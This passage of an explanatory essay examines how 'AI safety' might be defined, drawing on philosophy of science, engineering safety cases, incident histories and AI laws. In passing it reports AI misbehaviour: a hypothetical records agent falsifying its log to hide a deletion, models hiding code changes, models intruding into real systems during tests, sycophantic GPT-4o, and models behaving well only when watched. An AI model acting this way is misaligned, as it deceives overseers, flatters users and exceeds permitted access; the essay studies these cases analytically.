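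Webb discusses a 1961 paper by Renford Bambrough, who believed that Wittgenstein had solved the old problem of what things with the same name have in common. Bambrough's illustration used five objects and five features, with a different feature missing from each object:

ABCD, ABCE, ABDE, ACDE, BCDE

Any two of the objects share three features, but no feature belongs to all five.

Research projects in AI safety could be related by family resemblance, with overlapping features but no single feature common to all of them. The features might include experiments on current models, concern about loss of control, methods from safety engineering and membership of a particular community. Harding and Kirk-Giannini would answer that the projects share the aim of reducing harm from AI. But they admit that people often don't count work on bias as AI safety even when it has the same aim, so family resemblance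 may better explain how people use the label.

But family resemblance doesn't explain why a family stops where it does, since with enough imagination anything resembles anything else. Wittgenstein answered that people can draw a boundary when they have a purpose for one. They could measure in paces long before anyone fixed a pace at 75 centimetres. Similarly, a funder can fix what counts as AI safety for one grant programme while the rest of the field keeps working without a fixed definition.

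Other gaps in a concept appear only when something unexpected happens. Friedrich Waismann called this "open texture" in 1945. Suppose the cat next door grows to a gigantic size or comes back from the dead. *Open Texture and Analyticity* (Shapiro and Roberts, 2019) explains that the established use of the word "cat" and the facts about the animal don't settle whether it is still a cat. Vagueness is easier to deal with. People can agree, for example, to call a man tall if his height is at least 1.835 metres. But they can't close every gap of Waismann's kind in advance, because they don't know where the next one will be.

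Waismann thought that even "gold" had open texture, since a metal might pass every chemical test for gold and also give off a new sort of radiation. Many philosophers influenced by Kripke and Putnam would let scientists decide whether that metal was gold. *Wittgenstein and Waismann's open texture* raises another objection, that Waismann doesn't properly separate questions about meaning from questions about knowledge.

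Nobody may know whether a model will evade its developers' controls, but experiments can narrow that gap in knowledge. Lin and colleagues used the term "unintended harm" to distinguish safety from security, which works well as long as only people have intentions. If a model evades its controls on purpose and somebody gets hurt, whether the harm is "unintended" depends on whether the term means "not intended by a human", and no experiment on the model can settle that.

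Shapiro and Roberts notice that open texture often appears when an assumption fails. People once assumed that the woman who produced the egg also carried the child, until technology separated the two roles. They could then have stretched "mother" to cover one role or both, used it in two senses, or coined terms such as "gestational mother". Lawmakers and standards bodies will have the same options when AI makes one of their assumptions false. Waismann's argument is a reason for them to make their definitions easy to revise, but not to do without definitions.

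### Playing the same game

*Essentially Contested Concepts* (Gallie, 1956) describes words that people will always argue about, and reasonably so. Gallie, a philosopher, imagined a championship in a game like skittles, with no points or judges, where the champions are whichever side plays best. One team relies on speed and another on aim, and each team's supporters insist that theirs are the true champions. Gallie thought that "art", "democracy", "social justice" and "a Christian life" worked in much the same way, and gave seven conditions for such a concept.

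| Gallie's condition | Does "safe", said of an AI system, meet it? |
|---|---|
| The word credits something with a valued achievement | Yes. Calling a product safe recommends it |
| The achievement has several parts | Yes. The system must avoid many kinds of harm to many people |
| People can rank the parts differently | Yes. Some put extinction first, others discrimination or physical injury |
| The achievement can change with circumstances, in ways nobody can predict | Yes. The engineers who made lifts safe didn't have to think about emotional dependence |
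| Each side knows that others dispute its use, and has some grasp of their criteria | Partly |
| All sides accept the authority of an original exemplar | Doubtful |
| Competition between them plausibly develops the achievement as well as possible | Unproven |

Some people do defend one meaning of "AI safety" against others. Yudkowsky defended a narrow meaning, and Lazar and Nelson a wide one. But Roytburg describes subfields that share terms such as "alignment" but differ in motives and scope, and a researcher who has never noticed the other meaning of a term isn't contesting it.

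The need for a shared exemplar is a bigger problem. In Gallie's example of a game, the teams count as rivals because they all learned from the same great team of the past, one by copying its speed and another by copying its aim. Gallie concedes that without an exemplar, people may merely be using one word for two different things. AI safety has no agreed starting point, since Fearnley and Habli begin with safety engineering and Krueger with the fear of extinction. Yudkowsky, who wants separate names for work on extinction and work on fair lending, in effect denies that the two groups are arguing over the same concept.

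Gallie applies this condition loosely to his own examples. For democracy he accepts a long, vague tradition of revolts and reforms against inequality, and for art he allows several independent traditions. By that standard, the effort to make dangerous technology less dangerous might serve as the exemplar for AI safety. But with an exemplar that broad, it is unclear whether people who use the term share a concept or just a word.

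Gallie's fast bowlers became so good partly because they were competing for the accurate team's supporters. Fearnley and Habli see both benefits and conflict in the broadening of "safety". Gallie warned that competition might do too much harm, for instance by producing "savage political cleavages". Nobody has compared the harms and benefits of competition for AI safety.

Gallie's account fits the evaluative part of safety quite well. It fits the name of the field less well, because saying that a paper belongs to AI safety doesn't praise it in the way that calling a chatbot safe does. It also fits the factual part poorly. Two people who disagree about how often a chatbot encourages suicide can settle the question by counting, so their dispute needn't be endless.

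Gallie thought that endless disputes could be rational. A wavering supporter of one team might see another play brilliantly and change sides for a good reason, while more committed supporters were impressed but kept their allegiance. Similarly, a researcher who has always prioritised extinction risk might read about a chatbot user's suicide and give present harms more weight. Colleagues might not change their priorities, but they could see why the case mattered. Gallie hoped that people who recognised an essentially contested concept would treat rival uses as having "permanent potential critical value", though he admitted that some might prefer to "cut the cackle" and get rid of their opponents.

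A regulator can't wait out an endless dispute over what "safe" means. It can set a tolerable level of risk for its own purposes and give its reasons, but it can't claim to have discovered what the word already meant.

### Fields without agreed concepts

People who work on alignment often call their field "pre-paradigmatic". Dovetail's *Pre-paradigmatic* explains that researchers largely agree on a cluster of problems but have no generally agreed set of concepts, theories and methods. The term comes from Thomas Kuhn's *The Structure of Scientific Revolutions* (1962). One of Kuhn's examples is the study of electricity in the early eighteenth century, when there were almost as many views of its nature as there were important experimenters. They still made discoveries. For example, some thought electricity was a fluid and tried to bottle it, which led to the Leyden jar, a device for storing charge.

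Benjamin Franklin's work, rather than a definition, ended this period. It explained the jar and much else well enough that others could build on it. A paradigm here is an achievement that scientists take as a model. Kuhn held that they can agree on the model without agreeing on the rules behind it, and used Wittgenstein's remarks about games to explain how. So calling AI safety pre-paradigmatic isn't a good argument for defining it first. If anything, it suggests that researchers should look for a result that others can use as a model.

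Berg (2022) tried to speed up the building of a paradigm by proposing a framework for the whole field in a series of forum posts, *Paradigm-Building for AGI Safety Research*. Berg asks, in order, what kind of learning algorithm an AGI will use, what could go wrong with it, how people could control it, how they could put those controls into practice, and how long they have. The questions and their order are sensible, but they offer little to someone who studies biased hiring software, because the framework is for AGI safety and begins with the principles of effective altruism, a movement that tries to work out how to do the most good. Berg had to choose a scope before organising the research, and a paradigm built this way would unite the people who had already accepted that choice.

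"Pre-paradigmatic" also suggests that a paradigm will come. Kuhn left it open whether parts of social science had one yet, and he set medicine, technology and law apart from the sciences because they exist mainly to serve external needs. AI safety looks more like medicine than like the study of electricity. It could acquire a paradigm for explaining why models misbehave, but people would still have to decide how much misbehaviour to tolerate.

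In a 1992 article on immunology, the historian of science Ilana Löwy argued that loose concepts can help different professional groups cooperate. One such concept in immunology is the "self", roughly whatever the immune system treats as part of the body and doesn't attack. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, it has served as the central theme that holds a very diverse discipline together. Fagan (2023), in *Immunology and Population Health*, describes immunologists who regularly work well with doctors and experts in population health despite having no major consensus on theories, methods or concepts. Fagan attributes this partly to the many sides of what they study.

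But a field can split when its researchers don't share a definition. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Biological Notion of Self and Non-self* describes immunology as "fractured into communities barely conversant with each other", each with its own understanding of "self". AI safety and AI ethics seem similarly divided. Immunologists can still check their ideas against what happens to patients, since a transplanted kidney will survive or fail no matter what anyone means by "self". AI researchers can similarly check their predictions about what a model will do, but no experiment can show that they have tolerated too much.

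## How could practice produce a definition?

People who hold the practice-first view expect a definition of AI safety to come out of building, testing and regulating AI systems, but it isn't obvious how it could. A tester who can't say what safety is seems to have no way of knowing whether this year's tests measure it better than last year's. Scientists once faced the same problem with temperature, and Hasok Chang, a historian and philosopher of science at Cambridge, has studied how they solved it.

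### From shivering to thermometers

Chang describes the problem in The HPS Podcast's *Hasok Chang on 'Epistemic Iteration'*. A mercury thermometer is accurate only if mercury expands evenly as it gets hotter. Checking this by plotting the mercury's volume against the real temperature requires a thermometer one already trusts. A good theory of heat could settle the matter, but nobody can build one without reliable thermometers.

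People started instead with the feeling of hot and cold, which they knew to be unreliable. They noticed that liquid in a glass tube rose when the air felt warm and fell when it felt cool. Historians call this device a thermoscope because it has no numbers on it. People trusted it because it agreed with their senses, and then found that sometimes it didn't. After one hand has been in hot water and the other in cold, the same lukewarm water feels cold to the first and warm to the second, but the thermoscope gives a single reading. Isaac (2019) notes in *Epistemic Loops and Measurement Realism* that caves seem cooler in summer than in winter, but the instrument shows that they are warmer. Scientists sided with the instrument because it was more consistent.

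To mark a scale on a thermometer, its makers needed fixed points, meaning events that always happen at the same temperature. NYU's *Inventing Temperature*, a set of course notes on Chang's 2004 book of that name, lists 22 proposals made between about 1600 and 1771. They include a candle flame, melting butter, the cellars of the Paris Observatory and the hottest water in which a person could hold a hand still. In 1693 the astronomer Edmond Halley complained that thermometers followed "Standards kept by each particular Workman", with no agreement between workshops.

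Boiling water became a standard fixed point for thermometers, though its temperature isn't fixed either. It varies with air pressure, so in the 1770s a Royal Society committee recommended a standard pressure. It also varies with the air dissolved in the water and with the vessel. Jean-André De Luc spent four weeks shaking a flask of water to get the air out, and found that the purged water didn't boil until 112.2°C. In 1812 Joseph-Louis Gay-Lussac found that water boiled at 100.000°C in a metal vessel and 101.232°C in a glass one. Henry Cavendish recommended putting the thermometer in the steam, where the temperature was steadier. But around 1880 John Aitken showed that the temperature of steam isn't fixed either, because steam with no dust to condense on can cool below the expected temperature without condensing. Chang concludes that these fixed points had worked partly by luck, because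 water on Earth usually contains air and air usually contains dust.

By Aitken's time there was also a theory that water boils when its vapour has enough pressure to overcome the atmosphere. Aitken could therefore define the boiling point without mentioning bubbles, as the temperature at which water evaporates into an atmosphere of its own vapour at a standard pressure. This definition came nearly three centuries after the candle flame, and nobody could have written it at the start.

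Chang calls the process epistemic iteration. Each stage builds on the one before and can also correct it. The name comes from mathematics, where people solve some equations by making a guess and repeatedly improving it. The notes on a later chapter in NYU's *Inventing Temperature* use Newton's method as the example:

new guess = x − f(x) / f′(x)

In Plato's *Meno*, a slave boy trying to find the side of a square with an area of eight square feet guesses 3 feet. Newton's method, applied to f(x) = x² − 8, improves that guess to 2.8333 and then to 2.82843, which is correct to five decimal places. Chang points out that epistemic iteration has no such formula for getting from one stage to the next, and admits that how people do it needs more study.

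Chang judges whether a later stage is better by virtues such as consistency and precision. He denies that progress can mean getting closer to the truth, since nobody can compare a thermometer with the real temperature directly. Isaac thinks this gives up too much. In the early twentieth century, physicists measured Avogadro's constant, the number of particles in a standard amount of a substance, using the jiggling of small particles in a fluid, the electric charge on drops of oil, and the blue of the sky. These methods rested on different assumptions but gave about the same number, and Isaac argues that the world itself must be responsible for the agreement.

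The rate at which a chatbot harms its users could be checked in a similar way to Avogadro's constant, by measuring it with several independent methods. If clinicians' reviews of transcripts, automated graders and a user survey all produced similar rates, they would probably be measuring something real. Insurers, regulators and customers might also converge on a tolerable rate, but that would be a bargain, and people with other values could strike a different one.

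### Insurers, regulators and customers

In older industries, something like Chang's process did produce a definition of safety. Fearnley and Habli, drawing on the work of the engineer Nancy Leveson, describe the discussions that led to it. The customers, regulators and insurers who took part wanted different things. An insurer pays for accidents, for example, while a manufacturer pays for precautions, so neither could simply adopt the definition that suited it.

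The results include ISO/IEC Guide 51, which defines safety as "freedom from unacceptable risk", and IEC 61508, a standard for electronic safety systems that the car industry adapted into ISO 26262. Companies often use compliance with such standards as evidence that they have met their legal duties. An organisation can also have influence without legal power. Underwriters Laboratories, an American testing body, couldn't stop anyone from using an unsafe electronic product, but people came to judge whether products were safe by whether they carried its mark.

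Engineers also learned to recognize less obvious dangers. A cockpit display that shows too much at once can slow a pilot's reactions, so safety assessments came to cover overload, fatigue and distraction. Khlaaf's account of failure also resembles one of Chang's corrections. Hardware parts fail at random, and engineers can measure how often. Software doesn't wear out, but a fault in it causes a failure whenever the triggering conditions occur. Engineers can fix the fault only by changing the design or some other part of how the software was made. If they applied the hardware concept to software, they would measure failure rates and miss the design error, so they now treat systematic failure as a separate category.

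Fearnley and Habli give the history of the definition in one sentence, so it is more an illustration than a proof. That sentence also leaves out how many people were hurt while the parties worked out what "safe" should mean.

### Five steps for AI

Einarsson and colleagues come closest to a plan for producing a definition of AI safety through practice. Their plan grew out of a January 2023 workshop held by a research centre at Northwestern University. They think the standard for a safe aircraft is fairly clear. It should arrive with its passengers unharmed and without damaging the environment. For an AI system, they mention several possible standards: doing no harm, doing more good than harm, doing less harm than whatever it replaces, or only having the potential to do less harm in future. They start from particular harms rather than choosing one of these standards.

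Their first step is to identify types of harm by asking safety specialists in older fields and studying records such as the AI Incident Database. They sort harms by who suffers. A system that mistakenly fires an employee harms an individual, hiring software that learns to reject women harms a group, and a system that radicalises part of the population harms society. They usually attribute individual harms to bugs or poor design, group harms to biased data, and societal harms to systems that work correctly but reach huge numbers of people.

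The next step is to map kinds of system to kinds of harm, so that the developers of a new recommendation system would know to look for echo chambers. The third is to measure the harms. People at the workshop thought that scale mattered as much as the effect on each person, which suggests a formula like

total harm = harm to each person × number of people affected

Suppose a self-driving car accident scores 1,000 and an evening of feeling bad about one's body after scrolling through social media scores 0.01. Multiplying each score by the number of cases gives 50,000 for fifty accidents and 100,000 for ten million bad evenings. Whether many small harms outweigh fifty crashes is a value judgment, which the multiplication makes easy to overlook. The formula also rates a car as more harmful when its manufacturer sells more of them, even if each car is as safe as before, which is useful to a transport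 ministry but would be confusing to a buyer.

The fourth and fifth steps are to remedy existing harms and to prevent new ones. Einarsson and colleagues hope that independent auditors could do for AI what Underwriters Laboratories did for electronics. They concede that both steps are largely speculative, because there are hardly any ways to get the owners of harmful systems to fix them. They also doubt that governments can write good laws until there is an AI safety community that can agree on which laws are needed, so some of the agreement they avoided at the start is needed later.

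Someone still has to decide which incidents count as harm before listing them. By Chang's standards this is no objection, since a rough sense of harm can serve as a starting point, as the feeling of hot and cold did for temperature. A bigger weakness is that Einarsson and colleagues expect to keep revising their measurements as new harms turn up, but don't explain how an audit might show that their original three types were wrong. Those types already look doubtful. When a warehouse robot punctured a can of bear spray, they classed the incident as harm to individuals, even though it sent a group of people to hospital.

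### A definition for one office

A safety case is an argument that a particular system is acceptably safe for a given use in a given context. To make that argument, people have to name the system, the use, the harm and the risk they would tolerate, so they can't stop at the "it depends" that Habli complains about. This gives them a definition of "safe" that applies in that context, even if nobody agrees on one that applies everywhere.

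Anthropic's pilot risk report (2025) is close to a safety case. It argues that its most advanced models of summer 2025 pose no significant "sabotage risk", the risk that a model's own actions contribute significantly to a later catastrophe. The report excludes threats in which harmful human intentions play a central part, as well as sycophancy, a model's tendency to tell users what they want to hear. A reader could therefore accept the whole argument and still think the models are bad for a lonely teenager.

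For a simpler example, imagine a company that uses an AI agent to handle its personnel records. The agent reads emails from employees, looks up or changes entries in a database, and replies. It deals with 20,000 requests a year. A short safety case might look like this:

| Part of the case | What the company writes |
|---|---|
| System | One named version of the model, with access to email and the staff database but not to medical files |
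| Use | Updating addresses, bank details and leave, and answering employees' questions about their own records |
| Harm | Somebody sees a record they have no right to see, or a wrong entry costs an employee money |
| Tolerated risk | No more than two minor leaks or errors a year, and a leak of medical information less than once in ten years |
| Evidence | Trials with invented employees, a log of every change, and a person who approves changes to bank details |
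| What reopens the case | A new version of the model, a new tool, or any serious leak |

In Khlaaf's terms, the agent's access to everybody's records is a hazard, a condition that can lead to harm. In the table, the company has quantified the resulting risk. A tester can check a rate of two minor leaks in 20,000 requests, or one in 10,000, but not the claim that "the agent protects privacy." The employees should have a say in how much risk is tolerated, since it is their information. But nobody in the office needs a view on human extinction, or on whether privacy belongs to AI safety.

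Suppose the agent deletes an entry by mistake, restores it from an old copy and alters the log to hide the error. Nobody has seen a private record or lost money, so nothing unsafe has happened by the company's own definition. The company would surely want to change the definition to include falsified records as a harm, and it would stop relying on a log that the agent can edit.

Developers are collecting examples like this. Anthropic has published case studies of models altering records, hiding a code change and mislabelling a transcript, and wants them to provide "concrete anchor points" for otherwise abstract threats. The case studies could work a little like the thermometer's fixed points, because testers who define misalignment differently can still check their methods against the same examples.

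### When the testers felt something was off

An incident in April 2025 changed what OpenAI counts as unsafe. The company updated GPT-4o, a model behind ChatGPT, and the new version flattered people, fuelled their anger and encouraged impulsive actions. OpenAI began withdrawing it within days. Its *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) explains how the update got through testing.

Until then, the safety tests that could block a release had mostly covered harm by malicious users. OpenAI also tested for deception and hallucination (making things up), but used those tests more to track progress than to stop a launch. It had no release test for sycophancy. The results of its existing tests looked good, and users in a small trial liked the new version. Some expert testers said the model's behaviour "felt" slightly off. OpenAI released it anyway, and afterwards described this as "the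 wrong call". It promised to let problems with a model's personality or behaviour block future launches, even when nobody can measure them precisely.

Scientists learned to trust the thermoscope over the hand when judging temperature, but in this case people's own judgment was right and the measurement was misleading. The trial measured how much people liked the replies, and OpenAI had also used their thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings in training, which may have helped make the model sycophantic. The good trial result was therefore not the kind of independent confirmation that Isaac values.

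OpenAI's release process didn't yet test for emotional reliance on the chatbot either. By October, OpenAI had announced in *Strengthening ChatGPT's responses in sensitive conversations* (2025) that it would add emotional reliance and mental health emergencies other than suicide to its standard safety tests for future models. The company described its method as a cycle in which it defines a problem, begins to measure it, reviews the definition with outside experts, tries to reduce the harm, and measures again. This cycle is closer to Chang's process than the Northwestern plan is.

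It also shows two difficulties. The clinicians who rated the chatbot's replies agreed only 71 to 77 percent of the time about whether a reply was desirable, so their judgment is an imperfect measure. And OpenAI warned that future results may not be comparable with past ones because its guides to good and bad replies keep changing. If the share of bad replies fell from 10 to 5 percent after OpenAI revised the guides, readers couldn't tell how much of the fall came from a better chatbot and how much from a different definition.

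In July 2026, the tests turned out to be dangerous. OpenAI's models had already broken into another company during testing when Axios' *Anthropic's models compromised real-world systems during testing* (2026) reported similar intrusions by Mythos 5 and other Anthropic models. Anthropic blamed a misunderstanding with a testing partner, which had left the test environment connected to the internet. In its review of the incidents, Anthropic called the models' behaviour misaligned, even though they had kept trying to solve the exercises that testers had set them. Mythos 5 still attacked when reviewers edited a transcript to make it clearer that the situation was real. If a safe model were defined as one that sticks to its assigned task, Mythos 5 would have counted as safe.

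### Whose practice?

OpenAI and Anthropic each decided for itself what had gone wrong in these incidents and what to do about it. If practice produces the definition of AI safety, whoever does the work may end up setting that definition. *The Conscience Fallacy* develops this worry about developers' safety frameworks.

The paper borrows from computer security the idea that a policy divides a system's possible states into authorised and unauthorised ones, and that a breach is any entry into an unauthorised state. According to the paper, frontier safety frameworks work the same way. A company chooses the dangers, sets the thresholds and judges whether its own safeguards are good enough. Whether a model has "gone rogue" depends on whose policy it was under, since one company may forbid what another allows. Safety in the ISO/IEC sense depends instead on what society will tolerate, and covers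 the whole system, including its users and the misuse that designers could reasonably foresee. A gun in a locked safe is secure, the paper says, but a safe society is one in which people don't get shot. Laws can make the problem worse. California, for example, requires large developers to publish and follow safety frameworks that they write themselves.

OpenAI's tests fit this description quite well. The main measure in its October 2025 mental health tests is called "not_unsafe". OpenAI explains that a language model checks that a reply isn't "disallowed under the relevant OpenAI policy". A reply that hurts somebody in a way the policy doesn't forbid would pass. OpenAI consulted clinicians, but it chose them and decides what goes into the policy.

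A defender of the practice-first view can answer that starting from a self-serving standard doesn't commit anyone to keeping it. Thermometer makers also had their own standards until scientists began to press for common ones. Under Chang's "principle of respect", researchers should take the existing standard seriously at first but can overrule it later. OpenAI overruled its own tests after the sycophancy episode, partly because of how the model behaved with ordinary users.

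Chang also accepts that iteration can fail. Alchemists discovered many useful things but never found a way to make gold or live forever. In other cases, researchers may settle on something stable that isn't the best available. Psychiatrists worried about this because the diagnostic categories in their manual kept changing between editions. Chang told them that a stable result is worth something even if a better one exists. That is reasonable advice for psychiatrists, but it's less comforting in AI safety, where the companies being assessed have a financial interest in which definition is adopted.

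So the objection succeeds against leaving the definition to developers, but not against the practice-first view in general. In the engineering history, outsiders were part of the practice, and some of them could refuse to insure, buy or approve a product. *The Conscience Fallacy* proposes ways to give outsiders more of a role in AI. Incident reports would record which people made the relevant decisions as well as what the model did. A developer that kept its methods secret would have to show that its model did not cause a reported harm. The paper concedes that safeguards inside a model are necessary and can lower real risks, and it leaves open how effective current frameworks are.

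### Disasters that haven't happened

Engineers could learn about brakes from many brake failures, but nobody can learn about human extinction that way. Even much smaller disasters may be too rare to show up in tests.

Suppose testers run *n* independent trials and see no failures. If the true failure rate is *p*, the chance of such a clean result is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. To find the highest rate that the result leaves plausible, statisticians often set this chance at 5 percent:

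(1 − *p*)ⁿ = 0.05

The natural logarithm of 0.05 is about −3, so for large *n* the solution is roughly

*p* ≈ 3/*n*

After 10,000 trials without a failure, testers can rule out, with 95 percent confidence, only failure rates above about 3 in 10,000. An agent that failed at that rate and carried out a million tasks a day would fail about 300 times a day.

The company with the personnel records wanted medical leaks to happen less than once in ten years, or once in 200,000 requests. To establish this from trials alone, it would need to run 600,000 requests, thirty years' worth, without a leak. Keeping the agent out of the medical files, as in the safety case, is much easier.

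Even the 3/*n* bound is optimistic for AI, because it assumes the trials are independent and resemble real use. Khlaaf's point about systematic failures applies here, since thousands of similar prompts may miss a fault that one unusual prompt would trigger every time. Test results can also be steady for an accidental reason, as the boiling point was. If models behave well only when they can detect that they are being watched, a long run of clean test results will be weak evidence of how they behave elsewhere.

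Rare problems are hard to count even after release. OpenAI estimated that about 0.01 percent of ChatGPT messages show possible signs of psychosis or mania. Suppose a detector catches all of these and wrongly flags only 0.1 percent of other messages. Out of a million messages, it would flag 100 correctly and about 1,000 wrongly.

Engineers have a partial answer, which is to divide a disaster into steps and study each one. Suppose a catastrophe can happen only if three safeguards fail together, and each fails independently one time in a hundred. The chance that all three fail is

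0.01 × 0.01 × 0.01 = 1 in 1,000,000

Testers would need 3 million failure-free trials of the whole system to support that figure directly. They could instead support it with 900 trials by testing each of the three safeguards 300 times without a failure.

This reduction in risk depends on the copies failing independently. *The Conscience Fallacy* warns that copies of a model share its defects, a problem engineers call common-mode failure. If one copy does a task and two more check it, a single blind spot could make all three fail. The risk might then be closer to one in a hundred than one in a million.

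Near misses can also help. The models that broke into real systems in 2026 didn't cause a catastrophe, but they gave testers evidence about how one might begin. None of this helps much with a disaster whose steps nobody has imagined. A definition wouldn't supply the missing evidence either, though someone who wants to define safety first could fairly reply that it might prompt people to look for it. People who learn only from incidents learn most about the most frequent failures, such as rude chatbots, and could learn very little about extinction risks.

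### No time to settle

Thermometer makers took nearly two centuries to move from using a candle flame as a fixed point to using steam, as Cavendish recommended. OpenAI released five major updates to GPT-4o in about a year, and over roughly the same period it noticed many more people asking ChatGPT for deeply personal advice. A model and the way people use it may both change before a standards committee can agree on a definition that suits them.

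*The Conscience Fallacy* cites an older version of this problem, known as Collingridge's dilemma. While a technology is still easy to change, people can't tell what it will do, and by the time they can, it is hard to change. The paper suggests studying AI in one limited domain at a time and moving to larger systems as understanding grows. It notes that lessons from small systems won't always hold for larger ones. Competing companies would also need a strong reason to wait.

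Rapid change is a problem for the definition-first view too. A list of AI harms drawn up in 2020 and meant to be complete might well have left out emotional dependence on a chatbot. OpenAI made emotional dependence a standard part of its safety testing only about six months after the sycophancy episode, but it could move that fast because it didn't have to persuade anyone else. If insurers, regulators and patients' groups all had a say, the definition would be less likely to serve one company's interests, but it would take longer to revise.

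Some parts of a definition can stay fixed while others change. A leaked medical record does the same damage whichever model leaks it, so a standard could specify the harm and how often it may occur while testers keep revising their methods. American nuclear law specifies even less. It requires "adequate protection" of the public without defining the phrase, so regulators have to decide what it means for each reactor.

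## What happens when safety is written into law?

In 1954 Congress made "adequate protection" of the public a condition for running a nuclear reactor, and left a regulator to work out what that meant. Legislators who can't agree on a definition of AI safety could do the same. They can also rely on technical standards, as the EU has done, or write the law around a narrower kind of harm rather than "safety", as California and New York have. A bill introduced in Congress in September 2026 instead lists traits that no AI system may have.

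### Adequate protection

Under the Atomic Energy Act, the regulator must find that a reactor will provide "adequate protection to the health and safety of the public" before it grants a licence. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), which took over the job in 1975, gives the phrase meaning by writing rules about particular parts and accidents. Under one rule, emergency cooling must keep the metal tubes around the fuel below 2,200°F (about 1,200°C). The NRC presumes that a plant that follows all its rules protects the public adequately, but it can demand more when it learns of a new danger. After the Fukushima accident in 2011, it decided that adequate protection required American plants to prepare for a long loss of power, and it ordered them to do so.

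Courts have also shaped the phrase "adequate protection". In 1985 the NRC adopted a rule that let it weigh the cost of safety improvements at existing plants. The Union of Concerned Scientists sued, and in 1987 a federal appeals court held that the NRC may not consider cost when it decides what adequate protection requires, but may do so for improvements that go further. The NRC rewrote the rule without defining the phrase, and in 1989 the same court let it keep judging case by case what protection is adequate. By then, thirty-five years after the Act, lawyers knew a good deal about how the phrase applied, even though it had no written definition.

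The NRC does have a number, which it adopted as a goal in 1986. Accidents at a plant should add no more than 0.1 percent to the risk that people living nearby already run of dying in other accidents. If that risk is about 5 in 10,000 a year, the plant may add

0.001 × 5/10,000 = 5 in 10 million

The NRC treats this as something to aim for, and a plant can provide adequate protection without meeting it.

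The word "safe" has a similar history in American law. In 1980 the Supreme Court threw out a strict limit on workers' exposure to benzene, which causes leukaemia. Justice Stevens wrote that "safe" doesn't mean "risk-free", and that the regulator had to show a significant risk before setting a limit. He said a one-in-a-billion chance of dying of cancer from a drink of chlorinated water clearly isn't significant, but a reasonable person might well consider a one-in-a-thousand chance of dying from petrol fumes significant. He left the regulator to choose a threshold between these two risks, which differ by a factor of a million.

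Congress could require "adequate protection" from AI, but the standard would lack most of the institutional and legal support that made it work for nuclear power. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission can refuse a licence and keeps its own inspectors at the plants. The federal office that tests AI models, which has dropped "safety" from its name, is tiny and licenses nothing. Since a 2024 Supreme Court ruling, judges also no longer defer to an agency's reading of an ambiguous statute, so Congress would have to state clearly that it was giving the agency the power to decide what protection is adequate.

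The NRC also had an easier subject. Everyone agreed that it should stop reactors from releasing radiation, and people argued about how much protection was enough. It never had to decide whether social harms such as loneliness counted as safety problems.

### Standards that came late

The EU's AI Act, passed in 2024, lists "high-risk" uses of AI, including hiring, credit scoring and policing. It also treats AI as high-risk when it serves as a safety component in products such as lifts. Providers of these systems have to reduce the risks to health, safety and fundamental rights until the remaining risk is "judged to be acceptable". Engineers have long defined safety in the same way, though for a shorter list of harms, and like them the Act leaves open what counts as acceptable.

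Technical standards are supposed to fill the gap. A company that follows a "harmonised standard", one that the European Commission has requested and approved, is presumed to comply with the law. In May 2023 the Commission asked the standards bodies CEN and CENELEC for standards on ten subjects, including risk management, human oversight and accuracy. The standards were due in April 2025, but the bodies missed the deadline. The first draft, on quality management, went out for public comment in October 2025. The duties for high-risk systems were due to start on 2 August 2026 for the listed uses and a year later for products.

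Part of the difficulty was that the concept of safety was unsettled. Engineering standards grew out of long experience with injuries and broken machines, and existing international standards on AI risk were mostly written to help organisations manage risks to themselves. The Commission needed standards that protected other people, including from discrimination. Engineers know how to specify how hot a wire may get, but have little practice specifying how much more often hiring software may reject women than men. The EU's legislators had disagreed about what is acceptable and left the question to committees of technical experts, many of whom work for the companies concerned.

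In November 2025 the Commission proposed postponing the duties as part of a package called the Digital Omnibus. In the first version, the duties would have started six months after the Commission confirmed that standards and other support were ready, or twelve months after for products. At the latest, they would have started on 2 December 2027 for the listed uses and 2 August 2028 for products. Parliament and the member states dropped the link to the standards and kept the two final dates. The amendment took effect in July 2026, days before the first duties would have started.

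Missing standards were the main official reason for the delay, and a good one, because companies would otherwise have had to guess what "acceptable" meant. But they weren't the only cause. The Commission also cited missing guidance and governments that had been slow to appoint enforcement authorities. Companies had lobbied for a delay, and the Commission was cutting regulation more broadly to make Europe more competitive. The law didn't require a postponement. Following a harmonised standard is voluntary, and the Act lets the Commission write its own "common specifications" if the standards bodies are late. The EU could have used that fallback but chose to wait. People whom biased hiring software rejects will go another sixteen months without the Act's protection.

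### More than 50 people

California's first attempt to regulate advanced AI models, SB 1047, would have required developers to take reasonable care to prevent "critical harm". The bill defined this as "mass casualties" or at least $500 million in damage from certain causes, such as a chemical weapon or a cyberattack on critical infrastructure. The definition also included "other grave harms" of comparable severity. The bill didn't specify how many casualties counted as "mass". Governor Newsom vetoed the bill in September 2024.

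A year later he signed SB 53, which has been in force since January 2026. The text, reprinted in AGORA's *California SB 53* (2025), hardly depends on the word "safety" at all. Its central term is "catastrophic risk", a foreseeable and material risk that a developer's model will contribute materially to

- death or serious injury for "more than 50 people", or property damage of over $1 billion,
- "arising from a single incident",
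- in which the model gives expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon, or evades the control of its developer or user, or, without meaningful human oversight, carries out a cyberattack or does something that would be murder, assault, extortion or theft if a human did it.

The law applies to "frontier models", general-purpose models trained with more than 10²⁶ computing operations. Developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue have the heaviest duties. They must publish and follow a framework for managing catastrophic risk. Fines can reach $1 million per violation, according to CalMatters (2025).

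A statute can stipulate its own threshold for a catastrophe, and the legislature did so in this bill. An earlier California State Assembly analysis gives the threshold as more than 100 people, and an Assembly analysis of a later version gives it as more than 50. The change did not reflect a discovery about how large catastrophes are.

New York's Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act also began with a threshold of 100 people. The amended text, in the New York State Senate's *Section 1420* (2026), matches California's definition almost word for word. The Act takes effect on 1 January 2027. Developers must register by then and report safety incidents within 72 hours. Chip Dispatch's *New York Opens AI Safety Registration Portal* (2026) gives the maximum fine as $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones. The state's attorney general has set up a unit to enforce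 the law, as EconoTimes' *New York Attorney General Creates AI Unit to Enforce RAISE Act* (2026) reports. Illinois has also passed a frontier AI law, which starts in 2027. Because one state copied the other, New York and California now share a precise definition of an AI catastrophe, which the research field lacks.

SB 53's definition of catastrophic risk specifies the harm in detail but not how likely it has to be. A "foreseeable and material" risk could mean one chance in ten or one in ten thousand. The law instead requires each large developer to describe the thresholds it uses to decide whether a model could pose a catastrophic risk. This leaves the question of probability, and with it most of the judgment about acceptable risk, to the companies.

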